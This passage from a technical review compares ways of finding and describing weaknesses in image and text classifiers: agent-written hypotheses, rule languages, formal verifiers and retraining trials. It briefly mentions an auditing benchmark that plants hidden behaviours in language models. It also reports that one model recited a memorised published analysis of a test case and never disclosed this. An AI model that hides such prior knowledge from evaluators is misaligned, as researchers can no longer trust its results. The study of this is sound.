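5. A separate copy of the language model writes ten descriptions of images that should score high if the conclusion is right, and ten that should score low. An image generator draws them and the classifier scores them.
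6. If the average scores of the two groups are too close, the agent studies the mismatches and returns to step 2.

A test program might look like this invented and simplified example:

```
photos = text2image(["a wooden bench in a park"] * 3)
edited = edit_images(photos, ["make the bench metal",
                              "change the park to a beach",
                              "make it night"])
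display(call_classifier(photos), call_classifier(edited))
```

If only the metal bench loses much of its score, the classifier probably depends on wood. The programs here are experiments that the search uses to produce a sentence, whereas program synthesis produces a program.

The agent can run up to ten rounds but usually stops after two to four. Ten rounds cost about $3, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes.

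Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 classifiers with 18 kinds of planted dependence, including colour, material, setting, and the age or gender of a person in the picture. Each classifier combines an object detector with a second network that checks a condition, such as "the bird is on a beach". If the detector finds a bird but the condition fails, the classifier reduces the score. The flaw's strength is easy to adjust, but the flaw is in effect one line of code with a plain-English description, rather than something trained into a network.

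SAIA's conclusions predicted the classifiers' scores better than the conclusions of three simpler systems did, and SAIA's improved over successive rounds. Its results were weaker on the second measure, in which GPT-4 compared two descriptions, one from SAIA and one from a rival system, with the true description and chose the closer one. When the planted dependence was strong, GPT-4 chose SAIA's description in 59% to 62% of comparisons, where 50% would be a tie. This measure also doesn't show how often SAIA was right, since the closer description may still be wrong.

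The results are clearer for ten extra classifiers with two planted conditions. When a high score required both conditions, SAIA named both in four cases out of five. When either condition was enough, it named both in one case and neither in three. A similar agent without the self-check never named both. There were only five classifiers of each type, so four successes out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 28% to 99%.

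SAIA's instructions may also have helped. They tell it to consider settings and demographics, and they give a preference for surfboards on a beach as an example of a bias. The benchmark contains several beach and demographic flaws, so SAIA started out looking for roughly the right kinds of flaws.

Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on networks with no planted flaw. According to its output, the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to find pedestrians. On real photographs, the average score was 0.49 with a crosswalk and 0.07 without. The photographs may differ in other ways, such as how far away the pedestrians are, but the gap is large enough to be worth investigating. For CLIP and wine glasses, the corresponding scores were 0.27 and 0.21 on generated images, but 0.21 and 0.20 on real photographs. The gap on generated images may therefore be due more to the image generator than to CLIP.

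SAIA used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and current models would probably do better. It is less clear that giving the agent more freedom would help. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.1 explain what parts of language models do. It did about as well when given a fixed set of results in a single request as when it worked as an agent and designed its own experiments. In *AuditBench* (2026), which plants 14 kinds of hidden behaviour in 56 language models, agents did best with tools that only query the model. Some tools produced accurate clues that the agents failed to use well.

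Newer work on images has mostly used other tests. In *GH-ESD* (2025), a language model proposes patterns in an object detector's failures, and a vision-language model checks them against the images. *CB-SLICE* (2026) groups a classifier's errors by concept and measures how closely each group matches a known type of failure. A group can match well even if a reader would misunderstand its label.

### Sentences compared with programs

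Two engineers who run the same DSL rule on the same scenes will get the same precision and recall. But to test a sentence such as "the classifier prefers benches in natural settings", someone has to decide whether a city park counts as natural. SAIA leaves that decision to an image generator, so the result of its self-check depends on what images the generator produces for "natural settings".

Sentences can cover far more concepts than a fixed DSL. A language model can suggest fog, reflections or a child's hand on a teddy bear without anyone listing them first. This is a big advantage for photographs, where nobody has recorded the features.

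A plausible but wrong description could easily pass the self-check. One of the planted classifiers preferred benches that were wooden or on a beach, but SAIA concluded that it preferred "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". Such benches are often wooden, so the generator would draw wooden park benches for the high group and perhaps metal benches indoors for the low group, and the scores would separate as predicted. A metal bench on a beach would expose the error, but only someone who already suspected that beaches mattered would think to try it.

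Rules in a DSL can mislead in the same way when two conditions match the same scenes, as with "night" and "street lamps on". A rule's measured precision at least limits how badly it can predict, if the new scenes resemble those used to measure it.

One study, *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), compares the two approaches fairly directly, though it concerns decisions by language models rather than failures of image classifiers. It trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions according to hidden decision trees, each using one to four of the ten facts in a case. Each method was given ten decisions and had to predict the rest. One method searched for decision trees that fitted the ten examples and combined their predictions by vote. In the others, GPT-5.1 wrote a rule in words and GPT-4.1 applied it. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, each uncertain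 by about two percentage points.

| Method | Models trained to give no explanation | Models trained to explain truthfully | Models trained to explain falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |
| Rule in words | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Rule in words, with the model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Rule in words, with relevance scores from inside the model | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |

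The tree search did slightly better than words alone, but it had the advantage of a correct built-in assumption that the hidden rules were trees. A person also can't read a vote among many trees. The clearest lesson is from the third row, where a truthful explanation helped a lot and a confident false one made the predictions worse than having none. When the hidden rule had four facts, every method scored between 57% and 61%, so none was much use on the harder rules.

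*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looks for superficial patterns that text classifiers exploit. A language model describes each suspected pattern both in words and as a true-or-false Python expression. The system runs the expression on real examples, a second model checks that the results fit the description, and the first model rewrites the expression if they don't. This check matters because the expression can easily differ from the description. For example, `"no" in text` is meant to find the word "no" but also matches "know" and "note".

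A pattern passes only if it is associated with a class in two separate samples of the data. The system then edits each pattern out of some texts, without changing their meaning, and checks whether the classifier's answers shift. Of ten patterns, nine affected a classifier based on BERT, a widely used language model, and six affected one based on its successor RoBERTa. So a pattern's association with a class in the data was not enough to show that a given network relied on it.

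This is easier with text than with photographs. A line of Python can check whether a text contains a word, but to check whether a photograph contains a wooden bench, the expression would have to call another network, which makes its own errors.

### Why planted flaws may be too easy

A network usually learns a trojan very strongly, because the trigger almost always comes with the same wrong label. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* acknowledges that real debugging may therefore be much harder than finding trojans. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) gives some theoretical support for this. In a simple linear model, a search that ranks edits by how much they change the network's score finds unwanted features in order from strongest to weakest. Such a search is likely to find a planted flaw early but may not reach a natural one until much later.

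Researchers also choose flaws that they can put into words, so they know before the test that "fork" is a complete answer. An adversarial weakness to tiny changes in thousands of pixels may have no such answer, and a method could score 100% on forks without revealing anything about it. Because the planted flaws in these image tests are all visible objects, styles or settings, the tests provide little evidence about adversarial changes that people cannot see.

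Neither image benchmark includes networks without a planted flaw, so a method that always reports some weakness is not penalized for false alarms. Ravuru and Srivastava's results include something close to a test for false alarms. Their system found no exploited patterns in a sentiment classifier, and retraining the classifier to ignore the candidate patterns did not help, which suggests that the negative result was correct.

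A newer problem is that agents may have memorized the answers. Haklay and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 could recite the published analysis of one of their test cases, down to the individual components, yet it never mentioned this during the experiment. The answers to all 16 trojans are now public, including the four that used to be secret, so tests of current agents need new flaws.

### The test nobody has run

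No published study appears to have planted a flaw in a network and asked people to name it from a synthesised attack program or failure rule alone. Collevati and colleagues came closest by making certain vehicles rare in the training data and checking whether the learned rules mentioned them. But they did the checking themselves, already knowing what to look for. Nobody has run even that check on OPPSLA's attack programs.

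The test would be fairly easy to set up. For failure rules, researchers could train about 40 detectors on simulated scenes. Ten would have a flaw that the DSL can express, such as missing nearby cars at night. Ten would have a flaw that it can't express, such as failing in fog when the language has no term for weather. Ten would have a weaker version of a flaw from the first group, and ten would have no planted flaw.

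To test attack programs, the planted flaw should involve pixels. For example, researchers could train one classifier to mistake a cat for a truck whenever a bright yellow pixel lies on the cat's outline, and keep other classifiers without the flaw.

Each method would get the same number of queries. The comparison should include a language-model agent, a random rule of the same length, and a set of 20 failed images with no description. The image set is needed to tell whether readers learn anything from the program that they wouldn't have noticed from the images alone.

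Readers would first write down what they think is wrong with the network ("nothing" is allowed) before seeing multiple-choice options. They would then predict whether the network fails on each of 20 new images, half of which it gets wrong. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, suggests a similar standard, that an explanation based only on behaviour is valuable if it lets people predict new cases. The researchers would also record each rule's precision and recall, and the number of queries each attack program saves, to see whether these correlate with what readers understood.

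About 170 independent answers per method are enough to tell a true score of 50% from one of 65%, at the usual statistical thresholds. Answers about the same flaw are not independent, though, so planting many flaws is better than recruiting many readers for a few flaws.

Failure rules would probably reveal planted flaws well if their vocabulary can describe them, and poorly otherwise. Attack programs, which the search selects only for using fewer queries, would probably reveal all the flaws poorly.

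## Proofs: regions in which every input fools or does not fool the network

A description learned from samples can have high average precision and still be badly wrong in places where nobody sampled. In *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020) used a sampling method to find 24 sets of rotated, resized and sheared MNIST digits in which about 95% of the images fooled a network. They then tested the small corner of each set nearest the unaltered digit. In 14 of the 24 corners, fewer than half of the images fooled the network, and in nine of those, none did.

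A proof rules this out, because it covers every input in a region. Such proofs use a verifier, a procedure that takes a network and a set of inputs and calculates lower and upper limits on the network's scores across the whole set. If the lower limit for "dog" is above the upper limit for every other class, the network must answer "dog" for every input in the set.

### Proving a box by hand

The simplest verifier uses interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in the calculation with a range. In an invented example, a network has two input pixels, x₁ and x₂, and one neuron, h = max(0, 4x₁ − 2x₂). It answers "dog" if h is at least 1 and "cat" otherwise. The image (0.5, 0.6) shows a cat, and the network classifies it correctly because h = 0.8. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.1 finds a handful of adversarial examples and draws the smallest box that contains them. The table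 shows the calculation for this box and a narrower one.

| | Box around the samples | Narrower box |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.52 to 0.60 | 0.58 to 0.60 |
| x₂ | 0.50 to 0.66 | 0.50 to 0.66 |
| 4x₁ | 2.08 to 2.40 | 2.32 to 2.40 |
| 2x₂ | 1.00 to 1.32 | 1.00 to 1.32 |
| h | 0.76 to 1.40 | 1.00 to 1.40 |
| Precision | 72% | 100% |
| Recall | 92% | 32% |

The lower limit for h is the smallest value of 4x₁ minus the largest value of 2x₂. In the narrower box it is 2.32 − 1.32 = 1.00, so every image in that box fools the network. Recall, measured over all the adversarial images within the attacker's budget, is much lower than before. The adversarial images here form a right-angled triangle, and a box inside the triangle can fill at most half of it, so no box with 100% precision can have a recall above 50%.

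Interval arithmetic is exact in this example because each pixel appears only once. In a larger network, a pixel affects the scores by many routes, which interval arithmetic treats as independent. For example, x₁ − x₁ is always 0, but if x₁ lies between 0.52 and 0.60, interval arithmetic gives −0.08 to 0.08. Such errors grow from layer to layer. Verifiers such as DeepPoly reduce them by using limits that are linear functions of the inputs, but these are still approximate, so a failed proof leaves the answer unknown. A complete verifier always reaches a definite answer given enough time. One common kind turns the network into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with a yes-or-no variable for each neuron that could be either on or off.

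### Boxes full of adversarial examples

Dimitrov and colleagues automated the step from the first box to the second. Their method, PARADE, works as follows when the attacker may change every pixel slightly:

1. Collect 5,000 adversarial examples of one image, using two attacks, and fit a box around them.
2. Run DeepPoly on the box. It returns a linear function L(x) that is never greater than the wrong class's lead over its closest rival.
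3. If L is positive throughout the box, stop, because every image in the box is adversarial.
4. Otherwise shrink the box and return to step 2.

If lⱼ and uⱼ are the lower and upper limits for pixel value j, the shrinking step chooses the new limits that

maximise Σ (uⱼ − lⱼ) subject to min L(x) ≥ −p,

where the minimum is over the new box, which must lie inside the old one. The number p starts only slightly below the current shortfall, so the box shrinks cautiously. DeepPoly's limits usually become more accurate as the box gets smaller, and a large early cut would remove images that a later round could have proved adversarial.

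The narrower box in the invented example is the solution for p = 0. Raising the lower limit of x₁ by 0.01 raises the lowest h by 0.04, while lowering the upper limit of x₂ by 0.01 raises it by only 0.02, so the solution cuts only the range of x₁. Dimitrov and colleagues compared their method with uniform shrinking, which moves every side by the same amount. In the example, uniform shrinking would leave x₁ fixed at 0.56 and x₂ between 0.54 and 0.62.

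The next table gives the number of boxes that each method proved and the median number of images in a box.

| Network | Neurons | PARADE | Images per box | Uniform shrinking | Images per box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,610 | 53 of 53 | 10¹²¹ | 41 of 53 | 10²⁴ |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 3,604 | 32 of 32 | 10⁴⁹⁴ | 31 of 32 | 10³³⁹ |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 48,064 | 28 of 29 | 10¹³⁷ | 15 of 29 | 10⁹ |
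| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 4,852 | 44 of 44 | 10⁴⁸⁶ | 28 of 44 | 10³⁶⁰ |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 62,464 | 36 of 36 | 10⁵⁷³ | 26 of 36 | 10³⁸⁰ |

Even a box containing 10⁵⁷³ images is a minute part of the space that the attacker could use. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the box averages about 1.5 settings per value. If each value has the usual 256 levels, the attacker's budget for that network allowed about five settings per value, or some 10²¹⁴⁷ images. PARADE can also produce regions with sloping sides, which are larger but take longer to compute and are even harder to put into words.

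The method's results are easier to read when the attacker rotates or resizes the image instead of changing pixels. The region then has only three or four dimensions, so an engineer can read a result such as "rotated by 4 to 7 degrees and enlarged by 10% to 12%" (an invented example). On the small MNIST network, PARADE proved 51 of 54 regions of rotation, resizing and shearing, in about 13 minutes each. But each proof applies to only a single photograph or digit, so it has almost no recall as a description of the network's weaknesses.

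### Conditions on neurons that guarantee an answer

A condition on a hidden layer can cover many different images. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) looked for activation patterns that imply a particular output, and used proofs to check that they do. Kim and colleagues added the same kind of pattern to their scene rules, but without a proof.

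Their small demonstration network has two inputs and two neurons in its first hidden layer, N₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and N₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂). They ran it on five inputs and recorded which neurons were on.

| Input | N₁ | N₂ | Answer is class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, 0) | on | on | yes |
| (4, 3) | on | on | no |
| (0, 1) | off | on | no |

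A decision tree learned from this table gives the candidate "N₁ on and N₂ off" for class 1. The method discards the pattern "both on" because it can lead to either class. The proof step must then show that the candidate holds for all inputs. The second layer computes max(0, 0.5N₁ − 0.2N₂) and max(0, −0.5N₁ + 0.1N₂). If N₂ is 0 and N₁ is positive, the first value is positive and the second is 0, which the output layer maps to class 1. The rule came from two inputs but holds for the whole wedge where x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.

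For larger networks, Gopinath and colleagues used Reluplex, a verifier that searches for a counterexample. If it finds one, the method adds conditions on more neurons and runs Reluplex again. They tested this on a 300-neuron network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. A pattern in the fifth layer matched 109,417 of about 384,000 recorded situations, and every matching situation called for no turn. Reluplex proved a stricter version of the pattern within five minutes.

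ACAS Xu has only seven inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so a person can understand boxes over its inputs. According to one box, the network outputs "clear of conflict" when the distance is between 31,900 and 37,976, the drone's speed is between 414 and 507, and the angles and the other aircraft's speed are within stated limits. Domain experts judged boxes like this to be valid and new to them. But some of the boxes came from patterns that Reluplex couldn't prove within 12 hours, so the experts' approval doesn't show that a particular box was proved.

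The method can also describe failures. Gopinath and colleagues took a handwritten 1 that an MNIST network misclassified as a 2, and computed a box of images around it that the network also misclassifies. They suggest that developers study these images and retrain the network on them. Because a box over 784 pixels is hard to read, they display it as two pictures, one with every pixel at its lower limit and one with every pixel at its upper limit.

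*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) turned the technique into a public tool that also allows conditions such as "neuron 7 is at most 3.86". The paper gives three example rules for an MNIST network. All three had 100% precision on the training images, but some did better than others on new images.

| Rule predicts | Training images matched | Precision on new images | Recall on new images |
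|---|---|---|---|
| A correctly recognised 5 | 4,332 | 100% | 78% |
| A correctly recognised 2 | 917 | 95% | 18% |
| An error | 54 | 80% | 30% |

Three rules are too few for a firm conclusion, but Kim and colleagues had the same difficulty in describing failures from inside a network.

A "proved" result from Prophecy can cover a huge region or a single point, and a user has to check which. The tool first tries to prove a rule over a box that contains all the matching training inputs. If that fails, it fixes the hidden layer to the values that one input produces. If that also fails, it fixes the input itself, and the proof is certain to succeed because it covers a single image whose answer is already known.

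Patterns that mention fewer neurons match more inputs. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) describes searches for the smallest pattern that a verifier can still prove. The versions with a guarantee call the verifier too often to be practical for large networks, so the paper adds a faster method that first estimates which neurons are essential.

### The largest safe box

Researchers can also describe a network's weaknesses by finding regions that have none. In *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization*, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2023) start from a correctly classified input and look for the largest box around it in which the network's classification never changes. A box is maximal if widening any side would include an adversarial example.

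The invented cat shows why the region's shape matters. If both pixels may change by the same amount in either direction, the image is safe only up to changes of about 0.033. But the network also outputs "cat" whenever x₁ is at most 0.5 and x₂ is above 0.5, a box that covers a quarter of all possible images. Unlike the single number 0.033, this box shows that darkening the first pixel or brightening the second can never fool the network.

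Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's system, MaRVeL, finds such boxes by alternating between an optimiser and a MILP verifier. The optimiser proposes a box, starting with the input alone. The verifier checks it and returns the inputs in the box where the correct class has the smallest lead. The optimiser calculates how the lead changes around those inputs, then grows the box in directions that avoid them. If the verifier finds an adversarial example, MaRVeL returns to the last proved box and freezes the sides that let the example in. This last step comes from program synthesis, where a counterexample also removes part of the search space.

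In the two-dimensional demonstration, the input is (0.075, 0.93). One side of the box reaches the edge of the permitted range at step 25, and adversarial examples at steps 89 and 90 stop the other three sides from moving. The final box runs from 0.065 to 0.878 in the first coordinate and from 0.649 to 1 in the second.

On a two-dimensional dataset, the boxes averaged 93% of the best possible width, compared with at most 26% for earlier methods, which relied on approximate verifiers. Across the image and malware datasets, the boxes were 5.1 times as wide as those of earlier methods but took 19.9 times as long to compute.

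### Proofs against few-pixel attacks

Attacks on a few pixels are hard to verify because the attacker chooses which pixels to change. For five pixels of an MNIST image, there are about 2.4 trillion choices. Calzone, which Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen presented at SPLASH (2023), was the first verifier to give exact answers for such attacks. If an image is safe when an attacker may change any of 50 particular pixels, it is also safe for every group of five among them. Calzone therefore looks for a small collection of large sets such that every group of five lies within at least one set. For example, the sets {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} cover all six pairs from the pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8, so three proofs replace six. If the proof for a set fails, Calzone splits it into smaller sets. Its successor CoVerD, from *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*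 (2024), uses more efficient collections.

Both methods let every pixel in a set change at once, which is far more freedom than the attacker has. In *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks*, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) removed this excess freedom. Fast verifiers need convex sets, but the inputs an attacker can produce by changing at most t pixels don't form one, because a straight line between two of them can leave the set. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen proved that the convex hull of these inputs, the smallest convex set containing them, is the overlap of two simple shapes. One is the box of all permitted inputs. The other limits the total change to t, where moving a pixel all the way to either end of its range counts as 1.

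To find the lowest value of a linear function over this hull, a verifier only has to subtract the t largest decreases that single pixel changes can cause from the original value. In their example, a neuron computes 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃ and has a value of 3.95 on the original input. Changing the three inputs can lower it by at most 1.4, 3 and 11.55. If the attacker may change two of them, the lower limit is 3.95 − 3 − 11.55 = −10.6. The full box gives −12. The second shape alone gives 3.95 − 2 × 11.55 = −19.15, because it counts the worst change twice. In their small network, only the limits for the hull are tight enough to prove that the output is never negative.

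With many pixels, the second shape has almost the same volume as the hull but gives much worse limits, so volume is a poor guide to how useful a region is for a proof. Even the hull is rarely enough alone. When a single pixel could change, it did not prove any of the safe images from CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) safe. Inside CoVerD, however, the hull made the hardest tests 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast.

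*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026), the newest method, no longer requires all the changed pixels to lie in one set. One proof might cover every attack that changes pixel 1 and any four others, and 784 such proofs, one for each pixel, would cover all five-pixel attacks on an MNIST image. When a proof attempt fails, the method specifies a second changed pixel and continues. With a limit of 30 minutes per image, FocusBranch proved 641 of 740 images safe against changes to five pixels, compared with 375 for CoVerD with the convex hull and 100 for CoVerD alone. All 740 images were correctly classified and had no known five-pixel attack, but some of the 99 that FocusBranch did not prove safe may still be vulnerable.

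A complete verifier can settle questions that OPPSLA or any other attack leaves open. For one small CIFAR-10 network, Calzone showed that 61 of 70 correctly classified photographs are safe against every one-pixel change. These results would make good labels when searching for readable rules about which images are vulnerable, because a stronger attack can't overturn them. None of these studies uses them as labels.

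### Large regions, small networks

One drawback of proven regions is that they can be hard to read. A box over a CIFAR-10 image has 6,144 limits, whereas "distance under 9 m and night" has two conditions. All the readable results above come from problems with a few meaningful inputs, such as rotation angles or the speed of an aircraft.

Proofs are also limited in scale. The largest network in Dimitrov and colleagues' tests had about 62,000 neurons, and they say the verifiers they relied on cannot handle ImageNet. Proofs that cover changes to a few pixels have improved quickly but still concern small images. Deng and colleagues' largest network had 34,688 neurons, and they tested it on ten MNIST digits, allowing changes to up to three pixels. With the same limit on CIFAR-10, they proved four of five candidate images safe. By contrast, OPPSLA, which only has to run the network, attacks ImageNet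 classifiers.

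## Retraining trials: whether the rules found can make a network more robust

Describing a weakness does not fix it, even if the description is proved correct. The usual suggestion is to retrain the network. An engineer can use a rule such as "distance under 9 m and night" to generate thousands of new scenes that the network probably gets wrong, add them to the training data with the correct answers, and train again. The hypothesis is that the network will then do well on all scenes of this kind, including ones it was not trained on.

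A rule's recall limits how much retraining on it can achieve. Fixing every failure the rule matches would still leave the rest, and most of Kim and colleagues' failure rules miss the large majority of the detector's failures.

### The comparisons a trial needs

Networks often improve with any extra training data, so a trial should also retrain the network on an equal number of random new images from the same source. A second comparison should use ordinary adversarial training, which attacks the network as it learns and trains it on the successful attacks without looking for what they have in common. For natural failures, the second comparison should instead train the network on an equal number of individual failures. If either alternative works as well, the repair did not need the rule, although an engineer may still find it useful to read.

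Suppose an engineer tries all of these on the road scenes and measures the failure rate on new images (invented data):

| Added to the training data | Under 9 m, at night | 9 to 12 m, at dusk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 45% |
| 1,000 random scenes | 60% | 35% |
| 1,000 individual failures | 30% | 25% |
| 1,000 scenes that match the rule | 10% | 40% |

Retraining on scenes that fit the rule lowers the failure rate on such scenes by 70 points, but retraining on random scenes lowers it by 20. On the slightly different scenes at dusk, retraining with the rule helps less than either alternative. Most published trials measure little more than the first and last rows of the "night" column, which alone would make this trial look like a complete success.

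### Rewriting rules for text

The trial that comes closest to the full sequence, from search to human checking to retraining, concerns language. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, searched for search-and-replace rules that keep a sentence's meaning but often make a network's answer wrong. They used only the networks' outputs. The method works as follows:

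1. Translate each sentence into French and Portuguese and back to produce paraphrases. Keep those that preserve the meaning but change a correct answer.
2. Turn each of these into several candidate rules. The change from "What color is it?" to "Which color is it?" gives "What → Which", "What color → Which color" and "What [noun] → Which [noun]", among others.
3. Discard any rule that preserves the meaning less than 90% of the time. "What → Which" fails this test because it also produces "Which is he doing?".
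4. Choose a small set of the remaining rules that covers as many failures as possible.
5. Ask a person to accept or reject each rule.

The first and third steps need a measure of meaning. If P(x′|x) is the probability that the translation models turn sentence x into x′, the score is

S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x)).

The division matters because when a sentence has many good paraphrases, each one gets a low probability. If the models return the original sentence with probability 0.02 and a paraphrase with probability 0.005, the paraphrase scores 0.25. Ribeiro and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0008, based on crowd workers' judgements, so a paraphrase can pass even if it is 1,250 times less likely than the original.

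The fourth step looks for the set R of at most B rules that maximises

Σₓ max over r in R of S(x, r(x)) · SEA(x, r(x)),

where r(x) is the rewritten sentence, and SEA is 1 if the rewriting preserves the meaning and changes the answer, and 0 otherwise. Each sentence counts only once, however many rules break it. Suppose rule A breaks 60 sentences, rule B breaks 50 of the same 60, and rule C breaks 30 others. The best pair is A and C, although B breaks more sentences than C. Finding the best set exactly is too slow, so the search adds whichever rule contributes most at each step, which guarantees at least 63% of the best possible total.

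The rules are short and easy to read:

| Task | Rule | Example | Change in the answer | Correct answers that become wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a picture | What [noun] → Which [noun] | Which kind of floor is it? | wood → marble | 3.9% |
| Questions about a picture | color → colour | What colour is the tray? | pink → green | 2.2% |
| Questions about a text | ? → ?? | How long is the Rhine?? | 1,230 km → more than 1,050,000 | 3% |
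| Film reviews | is → was | Ray Charles was legendary | positive → negative | 4% |

Some of the rules also point to a cause. The training data for the picture questions had no questions beginning with "Which", and the trouble with "colour" probably comes from American spelling in the data.

In the first of two user studies by Ribeiro and colleagues, crowd workers had ten attempts to rewrite a sentence so that the network's answer changed but the meaning did not, and other workers judged the results. People succeeded in 34% of cases for questions about pictures and 25% for film reviews. The software's best paraphrase did about as well, at 36% and 26%. When workers chose from the software's top five paraphrases, the figures rose to 45% and 33%.

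In the second study, 26 people with graduate training in machine learning or language processing wrote up to ten rules for each task, then judged 20 of the software's rules. The table compares the rules they wrote with the software's rules that they accepted.

| | Picture questions | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers broken by experts' rules | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Correct answers broken by accepted software rules | 14.2% | 10.9% |
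| Time to write rules | 16.9 min | 12.9 min |
| Time to judge the software's rules | 10.1 min | 5.4 min |
| Software rules accepted, out of 20 | 8.7 | 17.3 |

The search clearly found more damaging rules than the experts did in the time they had. But the experts rejected more than half of its rules for questions about pictures, such as "on → in", so the automatic check on meaning was not enough. The study also tested only whether people could recognise a rule that preserves meaning, not whether reading the rules helped them predict new failures.

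Ribeiro and colleagues took the rules that at least 20 of the 26 experts had accepted, four for picture questions and 16 for film reviews. They applied these rules to the training sentences, added the altered sentences to the original data and retrained the network. They then applied the same rules to validation sentences that the network answered correctly.

| | Errors on ordinary sentences | Errors on rewritten sentences |
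|---|---|---|
| Picture questions, before | 44.4% | 12.6% |
| Picture questions, after | 45.7% | 1.4% |
| Film reviews, before | 22.1% | 12.6% |
| Film reviews, after | 21.3% | 3.4% |

The changes on ordinary sentences are no larger than those from retraining with a different random seed. The large drop on rewritten sentences supports part of the hypothesis, because these sentences were not in the training data. But the rules were the same ones used in retraining, so the trial shows that a repair carries over to new sentences but not whether it carries over to new kinds of rewriting. The trial also did not include networks retrained on an equal number of individual paraphrases, which might have taught them to ignore small changes of wording in general, including ones that no rule covers.

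### Harder scenes for a car detector

Fremont and colleagues retrained the car detector SqueezeDet on scenes generated by Scenic programs. They wrote the descriptions of hard scenes themselves, so their trials test retraining but not the search for such descriptions. Detectors are also usually measured by precision and recall, here called box precision and box recall. Box precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and box recall is the share of cars it finds.

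Fremont and colleagues' first trial concerned cars that partly hide other cars. The baseline training set had 5,000 images from "Driving in the Matrix", a collection of screenshots from GTA-V taken while the game drove a car by itself. They replaced a random 250 of these, or 5%, with generated images of overlapping cars. The table shows averages over eight training runs.

| Training set | Box precision, ordinary scenes | Box recall, ordinary scenes | Box precision, overlapping cars | Box recall, overlapping cars |
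|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 ordinary images | 72.9% ± 3.7 | 37.1% ± 2.1 | 62.8% ± 6.1 | 65.7% ± 4.0 |
| 4,750 ordinary, 250 overlapping | 73.1% ± 2.3 | 37.0% ± 1.6 | 68.9% ± 3.2 | 67.3% ± 2.4 |

Replacing images instead of adding them is a good design because both networks were trained on the same amount of data. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the six-point gain in box precision is probably real, but the gain in box recall could be due to chance.

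However, the new images also differed from the screenshots in other ways. For instance, every scene in the overlap test set has exactly two cars, so the detector may have learned what generated two-car scenes look like rather than how to handle overlap. A second trial therefore started from 1,000 generated two-car scenes, in which the cars usually overlap little or not at all. Replacing 10% of these with scenes of overlapping cars raised box recall on overlapping cars from 82.1% to 86.9%, and replacing 30% raised it to 90.1%. Results on the general two-car scenes hardly changed.

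The third trial started from the single image that Fremont and colleagues had diagnosed by hand, in which the detector reported one car as three. The detector failed mainly because the car was close to the camera and seen at a shallow angle. Fremont and colleagues replaced 400 of the detector's 4,000 training images and tested it on 400 general scenes.

| Replacement images | Box precision | Box recall |
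|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 92.7% |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the failed image | 78.7% | 92.1% |
| Any close car | 87.4% | 91.6% |
| A close car at a shallow angle | 84.0% | 92.1% |

The broader description worked better than the narrower one, although the narrower one is closer to the original failure. This suggests that the rule with the highest precision may not be the best one for retraining. The evidence is thin, since the results include no measure of variation between training runs. The copies are also a weak baseline, because a network learns little from 400 versions of one picture.

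### Failures summarised in a table

*Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), an earlier trial on the same detector, did use a search to supply the new images. An image generator pasted up to three cars onto a road background and varied 14 settings, including the cars' positions and the brightness. The detector learned from 1,500 such images and scored over 98% for both box precision and box recall on ordinary test images. Dreossi and colleagues then searched the settings for failures, defined as images where either score was below 75%.

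They recorded the failures in an error table, with one row per failure and one column per feature. For features without a natural order, such as the car model, they counted which combinations occurred most often. Among 500 failures, the combination of a forest road, one white car facing away and other cars facing the camera occurred 13 times. They described this as a failure to detect white cars driving away on forest roads.

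That sentence is stronger than the count supports. Thirteen failures out of 500 is a recall of 2.6%, and the table leaves out the images the detector got right, so precision can't be calculated from it. The generator may simply have produced many white cars on forest roads.

For features with ordered values, such as brightness, they used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the failures vary most. The interpretation is uncertain here too. They explain that a large value suggests the feature doesn't matter, but they read the large values in their results (0.74 for one car's position, 0.45 for brightness) as signs that the detector is sensitive to those features.

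The next table compares the retrained detectors on a mixture of failures from four search methods.

| Addition to the 1,500 training images | Box precision | Box recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.1% | 76.3% |
| Standard augmentation (cropping, flipping and blurring half the images) | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| 750 failures from uniform random search | 77.0% | 88.2% |
| 750 failures from a search that spreads its samples evenly | 79.8% | 88.3% |
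| 750 failures from a search that moves towards earlier failures | 78.4% | 78.7% |
| 750 failures from a random search that keeps them far apart | 76.7% | 88.2% |
| 250 failures from the error table | 76.6% | 88.1% |

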